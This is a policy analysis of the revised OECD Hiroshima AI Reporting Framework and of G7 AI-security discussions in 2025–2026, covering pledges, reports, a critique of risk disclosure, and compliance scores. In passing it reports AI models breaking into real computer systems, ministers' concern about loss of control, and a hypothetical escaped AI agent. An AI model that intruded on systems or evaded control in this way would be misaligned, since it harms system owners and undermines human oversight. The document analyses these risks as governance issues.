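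But the reader no longer learns that the chatbot invented notice periods, how often it did so, or what the firm did about it. The reader also can't tell how much work a company did, since Google could tick "internal red teaming" for the work of a large specialist team and this firm would tick the same box for six working days. The firm could restore some of the detail in later open fields, but it doesn't have to mention notice periods.

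Most companies' answers in 2025 were not this good. In Anthropic's 2025 report, the answer to this question only names three sections of the company's website. Even a fluent paragraph may have taken little work. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a guide for organisations that want to report, includes an account from the telecoms company KDDI, which gave the questions to a generative AI model and got first drafts based on public information within seconds. KDDI's staff then checked the drafts.

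The boxes will probably improve the weakest reports and make the best ones less informative. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for the OECD, because readers of the first reports most missed being able to compare them.

### What the OECD did and did not adopt

Most of the detailed suggestions for the revision came from Bogen and colleagues in January 2026, four months before the launch:

| Suggestion | Version 2.0 |
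|---|---|
| Match questions to an organisation's role | Adopted, though the lists for the two kinds of developer barely differ |
| Mix structured and open questions | Adopted |
| Cover who decides in high-risk cases | Adopted in 2A and 21A |
| Ask for more figures | A field for naming metrics, but not for their values |
| Disclose independent audits of the report | Not adopted |
| Separate existing measures from plans | Only on a few subjects, such as controls for agents |
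| Explain how governance has changed over time | Not adopted |
| State the report's intended readers | Not adopted |
| Let users filter reports by size and type of organisation | The form collects both, but the website offers keyword, country and reporting period |

The most important omission from version 2.0 is a question about whether the report has been independently audited. Auditors appear only among the groups with which a company might share incident reports or work to reduce risks. A reader who sees 20 boxes ticked under security therefore cannot tell whether anyone outside the company has checked any of them.

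The OECD has not explained why the questionnaire doesn't ask about audits. It may have worried that the question would make small firms look bad, since few can afford an audit, but few can afford independent red-teaming either, and the questionnaire has a box for that. The OECD could have added a yes-or-no question on audits without verifying anything itself.

Bogen and colleagues also suggested a separate, lighter form for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations for the main one. The OECD instead wrote a single form for everybody. This avoids two classes of report, but the form has to be easy enough for a firm of 20 people, which makes it rather undemanding for OpenAI.

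Changing so many questions after one round also makes progress harder to follow. The seven sections kept their titles, but readers comparing a company's two reports have to match the questions by hand. The comparison is worth making for some companies, such as NTT, which has filed again. The new form has questions on the bounty scheme and transparency report that NTT lacked in 2025.

### Pledges and reports

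By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new form. The list included Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many small French companies, but not Anthropic.

The OECD's register lists 31 reports under version 2.0 dated 2 October 2026, including those from Anthropic and Google, and four more from November. Of the leading American developers that reported in 2025, only Amazon has not reported again. Meta and xAI have neither pledged nor filed.

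Pledges have been a poor predictor of which organisations would report. Only about 20 of the organisations on the May list had a report on the register by the end of November, and Mistral AI still did not. More than a dozen organisations that were not on the list also filed reports, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT.

Some companies advertised their participation well before their reports were published. OpenText (2026), a Canadian software company, announced on 29 May that it had "today joined" the framework, but its report did not come out until October. The company described the framework as a way for organisations to demonstrate alignment with the G7's code, although a listing does not certify alignment.

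No French organisation reported under version 1, but ten had reported under version 2.0 by the end of November, more than from any other country. They include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. The French presidency's promotion of the launch probably explains much of this increase. Japan had eight, the United States seven and Canada four. Britain and Italy still had none, and neither did any of the 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations could not file under version 1.

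Nine of the 25 organisations that filed under version 1 had not filed again by the end of November, among them AI21 Labs, Amazon, Preferred Networks and SoftBank. Their reports were all more than a year old by then. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* kept the 12-month limit, but the old reports were still on the register. Strict enforcement would have been awkward, because most of the companies that did file again also took longer than a year, including Anthropic and OpenAI, whose previous reports dated from April 2025.

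Reports that reached the OECD by 1 September will feed into its next analysis, which follows the one by Perset and Fialho Esposito. The OECD had not published the new analysis by early December. The tick boxes will let its staff count practices instead of summarising written answers. But a finding that 60 percent of filers use independent red-teamers, for example, would describe only organisations that volunteered to report, and it would give a transport operator the same weight as Google.

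### Which risks, and which measures?

The most substantial criticism of version 2.0 so far comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. The researchers searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for any acknowledgement of 24 types of AI risk. A language model classified the relevant passages, and people checked the results.

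Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight points. Among the top 100, 41 percent mentioned discrimination, more than any other risk. Only 4 percent mentioned dangerous capabilities, and none mentioned the concentration of power in the hands of those who control advanced AI.

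The researchers separately surveyed 272 experts on AI risk and found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only two acknowledged the risk of misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values.

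These figures cover public statements, so a company that manages a risk well but never mentions it counts as silent. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when the researchers drew it up. A steel company may have little reason to write about misalignment, but the results for model developers are harder to excuse.

The finding most relevant to the questionnaire is about safeguards. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks. The researchers had planned to match each measure with the risk it addressed but could not, because companies rarely gave enough detail.

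Saeri and colleagues consider version 2.0 better than version 1, and they welcome its structured questions and its coverage of agents. They object that organisations can complete the form, and describe their procedures at length, without disclosing which AI risks they face or which measure deals with which risk.

Question 1 of the questionnaire is about how a company classifies risks, and question 2 about how it finds them. In 1A, organisations "may also describe" situations in which their systems could pose an unreasonable risk, but this is optional. In the invented housing chatbot example, the firm's open answer connected a risk (false notice periods) with a measure (quoting the agreement), but the tick boxes separated them.

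Companies might resist such a question because a list of risks could help someone sue them. According to the study, however, a company can acknowledge a risk without revealing how well prepared it is. It can state that attackers might exploit its AI systems, for example, without describing its defences.

The OECD does not appear to have replied to the criticism, but it could address it without redesigning much of the questionnaire. Question 7 already has a table where organisations enter the tools and practices they use at each stage of a system's life. A similar table could list the Code's seven kinds of risk, with columns for whether each risk applies and what the organisation does about it. The housing firm could fill in most of that table in a few minutes, while a developer like OpenAI would have to write something for weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication.

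## G7 summits of 2025 and 2026: from adoption to frontier AI security

Canada took over the G7 presidency in January 2025, and France followed in 2026. Canada mostly used the Process to help small firms adopt AI. Under France, the G7 returned to the severe risks on the Code's list because new models were unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, but the leaders gave the resulting work to other G7 groups.

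### Canada: adoption and small firms

The G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Canada, from 15 to 17 June 2025. In their statement on "AI for Prosperity", they promised to use more AI in government, help small and medium-sized firms adopt it, deal with its growing demand for energy, and widen access to it in developing countries. The statement did not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

The G7 leaders treated the Process mainly as a way to build customers' trust in companies that use AI. In a roadmap attached to the statement, they promised to turn the G7's shared principles into tools for small firms, publish a toolkit for deployers and "raise awareness" of the OECD's Reporting Framework. They named the Code only as part of the framework's full title and did not ask any developer to follow it.

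In Kananaskis, the leaders also called for AI that is "secure, responsible, and trustworthy", whereas the Code aims for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The G7's digital ministers have used the new phrase since then. The governments did not explain why they dropped "safe", but the Trump administration's preferences are a likely reason, as they probably are for the renaming of the network of AI institutes.

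The industry, digital and technology ministers met in Montréal on 9 December. Their declaration also covers quantum technology, supply chains and research security, and only three of its sentences concern the Process. The ministers credited the Reporting Framework with "reinforcing accountability" and noted the interest in its continued uptake (G7, 2025). They also encouraged the OECD to explore guidance that would help people understand the published reports, which could be useful but would not make vague reports more specific.

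Canada's most practical contribution was its *Toolkit for SMEs Deploying Artificial Intelligence*, which the ministers presented as building on the Process. It gives deployers, especially small and medium-sized firms, guidance on using AI responsibly. Deployers previously had no code of conduct of their own.

The Code received little attention even though the leaders made a record 70 commitments on digital technology at Kananaskis, about two-thirds of them on AI, according to Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*.

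### France: "Promoting Secure AI"

By May 2026 the G7 was worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model designed to find flaws in computer code. Such a model can help defenders repair a bank's software or help attackers break into it. Finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris that month and agreed to strengthen information sharing because of models like Mythos, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

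The G7 digital ministers met in the same city on 29 May. In their declaration, they made secure AI their first priority and adoption by small firms their second. Under the heading "Promoting Secure AI", they recognised risks from design flaws, cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They did not explain why their list omits nuclear weapons, which the Code's list includes. They wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks and created no new duties for developers.

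The ministers commended the revised Reporting Framework, calling it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making companies' risk assessments and reports more coherent. This endorsement was stronger than the one under Canada's presidency. The United States joined it, although the Process dates from the Biden administration. But the ministers did not mention the Code or the Guiding Principles.

As evidence of progress, they cited "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the framework. That engagement was then mostly pledges rather than reports, because the OECD had launched version 2.0 only the day before. Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, which relied on Le Monde, reported 56 new participants. Its examples include Google, OpenAI and Amazon, which had all filed reports in 2025, so not all 56 were new.

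### Evian and the "trusted partners"

On 12 June, three days before the leaders met in Evian, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, which cited national security, gave US allies a different reason to worry about advanced AI. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all users, including Americans. It had launched them only four days before the order, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

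About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including water, energy and health services, had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. They lost that access too. More than 120 specialists signed an open letter against the order.

At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations talked with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about getting around the restriction by giving selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* attributes this account to three unnamed diplomats. President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment. He expected progress within weeks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening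 access*, but the summit ended without a deal.

The leaders also had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) describes it as only the second formal session with private companies in G7 summit history. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged them not to split into separate camps over AI.

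*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) points out that the guests included the head of a leading AI company from each G7 country and India. Bitter takes this as a sign that the other G7 members want to depend less on the United States. The guest list alone is weak evidence, but Bitter also cites large European investments in domestic technology.

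The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) addresses frontier AI in one paragraph. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss its opportunities and risks further, including for jobs and the financial sector. They asked the G7's Cyber Expert Group, which works on the security of the financial system, to share more information and identify best practices, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with existing G7 groups. They gave the digital ministers no task on frontier AI, and the statement does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process.

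The omission is partly understandable because the Code covers how a developer should test and secure a model, not which countries may use it. The governments could still have connected the two, for example by requiring trusted partners to follow the Code's security practices. Neither The Straits Times nor Clubic reports that anyone proposed this.

The leaders asked their ministers to assess by the end of the year what progress had been made on protecting minors online, but they set no date for the work on frontier AI.

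### The ministers' meeting of 20 October

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. France then reconvened the digital ministers online on 20 October. Only the G7 members and the OECD discussed AI security. Five other countries, including Brazil and India, joined for a second agenda item on protecting minors.

France issued a chair's statement on AI security. 春夏冬 describes its contents from the Japanese government's provisional translation.

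The ministers discussed cybersecurity problems, unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Loss of control had not appeared in the May declaration. The Code covers part of this risk, namely models that copy themselves or train other models.

In October, the ministers discussed appropriate measures that providers of frontier AI models could take at every stage of development, including before and during deployment, to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks. This wording is very close to the heading of Action 1 in the Code. The main difference is that the Code tells developers to "take appropriate measures" rather than discussing measures they could take.

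**Information about incidents.** According to the statement, G7 members need a coordinated approach to identifying and understanding risks and incidents and to sharing information about them. This would add sharing between governments to the sharing by developers under Action 4. For example, if a company in Japan discovered that an AI agent had broken into its network, the Japanese government could warn the other members before the same thing happened to companies in their countries. 春夏冬 does not report a definition of an incident or a deadline for sharing information. The Japanese news agency Jiji Press reports in *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* that the ministers also discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks involving advanced AI and agreed to consider common methods for assessing risks.

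The ministers considered several ways to improve coordination. One was a dedicated high-level group that could bring the G7's separate groups together, including during serious, fast-moving incidents involving frontier models. They did not decide to create it.

### Why a chair's statement carries less weight

G7 digital and technology ministers adopted the May declaration as their meeting's outcome document, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. G7 members negotiate such declarations line by line and adopt them together. This one begins with "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers", so a government that later acts against it contradicts its own statement.

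A chair's statement is the presiding government's account of a discussion. Other members may have seen it and asked for changes, but they have not adopted it as their commitment. A presidency may choose this form because members disagree or because they have too little time to negotiate. It is unclear which reason applied in October.

The chair's statement attributes some points to the G7 members or to the discussion, but it attributes the view that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are "inherently global" to the French presidency alone. The same phrase appears in a declaration that France and five other countries, but not the United States, signed on 9 November. This does not prove that any member objected to it in October, but it would be consistent with a disagreement about how much international governance AI needs.

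Jiji Press wrote that the G7 had "agreed to strengthen cooperation". That wording seems a little strong for a document of this kind, particularly for the high-level group, which is still only an option.

### The four channels

Responsibility for AI security is scattered across the G7. A footnote to the chair's statement lists four existing channels that the members could build on, and a high-level group would connect them:

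| Channel | Who takes part | Recent work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Officials from digital and technology ministries | The Process and the Reporting Framework |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies | A list of the minimum information a supplier should give about the components of an AI system |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | A statement on the cybersecurity risks of AI |
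| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Diplomats; the group belongs to the foreign ministers' track | No particular project named in October |

Some of this work could help developers follow the Code. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) reported that Germany and Italy had negotiated the list of components, which the group published in May. The list gives developers a concrete way to document their AI systems, which the Code asks for under Action 1. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used piece of software, a company with such a list can quickly check whether its AI system contains that software.

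The Cyber Expert Group's statement, which HM Treasury (2025) published in October 2025, is more general. The group encouraged governments to monitor developments, work with companies and academics, and address new cybersecurity risks from AI.

The response to Mythos in May shows why the members might want a group above the four. The finance ministers discussed the model by name, but the declaration the digital ministers adopted ten days later does not mention it. Each group can work usefully within its own field, but an AI agent that attacked a bank through a software supplier in another country would concern all four.

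A high-level group would still need people with the authority to act whom governments can reach quickly. 春夏冬 makes a similar point about Japan, which would have to decide in advance how several ministries would work together. The group would also depend on information from developers, and the October discussion was about voluntary cooperation with them.

### How much the Process guided these decisions

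The Process most clearly influenced the wording of the October statement. Its discussion of developers' measures follows Action 1 so closely that the drafters almost certainly started from the Code. The statement also describes the Process and the May declaration as the basis on which the ministers explored closer cooperation.

春夏冬 considers this a good result for Japan. If the G7 had decided to build a new institution, its members would have had to compete over its design and leadership. Instead, the ministers want to use existing work, including a framework that Japan already helps to run. This reading of the diplomacy is fair. A common starting text can also save negotiators time, and the Trump administration's acceptance of the Reporting Framework in May suggests that the framework has survived a major change of government in the US.

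But the Process had little influence on what the governments decided to do, and none that was visible in Evian. The ministers returned to frontier AI because of Mythos and the summer's incidents, and would probably have done so without the Code. The Reporting Framework is also only one of several sources they want to use, along with the network of AI institutes, international and European standards bodies, and an OECD working party on AI governance.

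The framework would be of limited use in an emergency, because companies report only about once a year. A government dealing with an escaped AI agent would need to know within hours which systems the agent had reached. The reports could help governments prepare, for example by showing which companies claim to be able to interrupt their agents.

### What the compliance scores measure

The G7 has no official who checks whether members keep their promises. The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has published its own compliance scores since 1996. For each summit, its analysts select about 20 commitments and look for public evidence of what each member has done to meet them.

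A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group averages the scores and converts them to percentages, so that +1 becomes 100 percent and 0 becomes 50 percent. For example, six members fully complied with the Kananaskis commitment to sustain investment in AI programmes for small firms, and Japan and the United States partly complied, so the average is +0.75, or 88 percent.

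An average of 50 percent could therefore mean that every member had started on a commitment and none had finished, so it does not show that members did half of what they promised.

van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, found average compliance of 80 percent across 20 of the summit's 148 commitments. A promise to use AI in energy systems and supply chains also scored 88 percent. For the 2024 summit in Apulia, Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, found an average of 92 percent. The only AI commitment among their 20 was about inclusion and equal opportunities at work, and it scored 94 percent.

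None of the commitments in either report concerns the Code, the Guiding Principles or the Reporting Framework, so the high scores on AI are not evidence that governments have put the Process into practice. Kirton's figure of 91 percent for the Kananaskis commitments on AI, quantum and digital technology matches the average score for six commitments in the compliance report, three of which are about quantum technology.

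Over a longer period, Scott puts average compliance on digital commitments at 74 percent, slightly below the G7's overall average of 78 percent. Britain leads with 90 percent and Italy is last with 51 percent. The 74 percent average is hard to reconcile with Scott's figures for individual years, the lowest of which is 72 percent, so it is best treated as approximate.

Governments can also score well by making promises that are easy to keep. A government could probably have earned full marks for the leaders' promise to "raise awareness" of the Reporting Framework by holding a few seminars, though that promise was not among the 20 that the group assessed. The analysts measure what governments did after a summit, not whether the summit caused them to do it.

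The overall American score for the Apulia commitments fell from 95 percent in December 2024 to 75 percent by May 2025, after President Trump had taken office. The other members' scores stayed level or rose. The American result matters for the future of the Process because it shows that a new government can quickly abandon what its predecessor promised at a summit.

The group also grades summits as soon as they end, using a different method. Its analysts write down goals beforehand and then look for matching passages in the leaders' texts. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives cooperation on AI risk assessment a B. That grade seems generous, because the matching passages are the requests to finance ministers and cybersecurity agencies, which do not mention methods of risk assessment.

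### Other initiatives and plans for 2027

Canada wants something stronger than a high-level group. In September 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), the board would evaluate AI models before their release. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators. When the G7 ministers met four weeks later, they preferred to use existing bodies.

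France also acted outside the G7 through the declaration of 9 November, known as the Paris call. Its first signatories include Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. France and Canada were the only G7 countries on the first list, which did not include Japan, the country that started the Process. The declaration remains open to others.

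The signatories cited the "Hiroshima process" as one of several earlier efforts that had laid the groundwork. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would address one of the main weaknesses of the companies' reports to the OECD. They promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This is firmer than anything in the Code, but the Paris call is also voluntary, and most of its commitments depend on standards that do not exist yet.

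The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. The digital ministers welcomed this in their May declaration and looked forward to continued cooperation, but they did not hand over any specific work on the Process. The American government will decide how much time the G7 spends on AI security and whether it pursues the idea of a high-level group.

The United States' year as G20 host suggests what its priorities are. G20 innovation ministers met in North Carolina in September 2026 and called on countries not to introduce regulations that would hinder innovation, according to Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). That position allows for a voluntary questionnaire but little more. However, the United States also has its own security interests, and it might support closer cooperation on cyberattacks or a trusted partner scheme that it controls.

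Britain will preside over the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Code already includes disclosure and independent checks, but human oversight is not one of its eleven actions. The G20 would give these ideas a much wider audience than the G7 can, but it also works by consensus, so Britain would have to persuade China and Russia as well as the United States.
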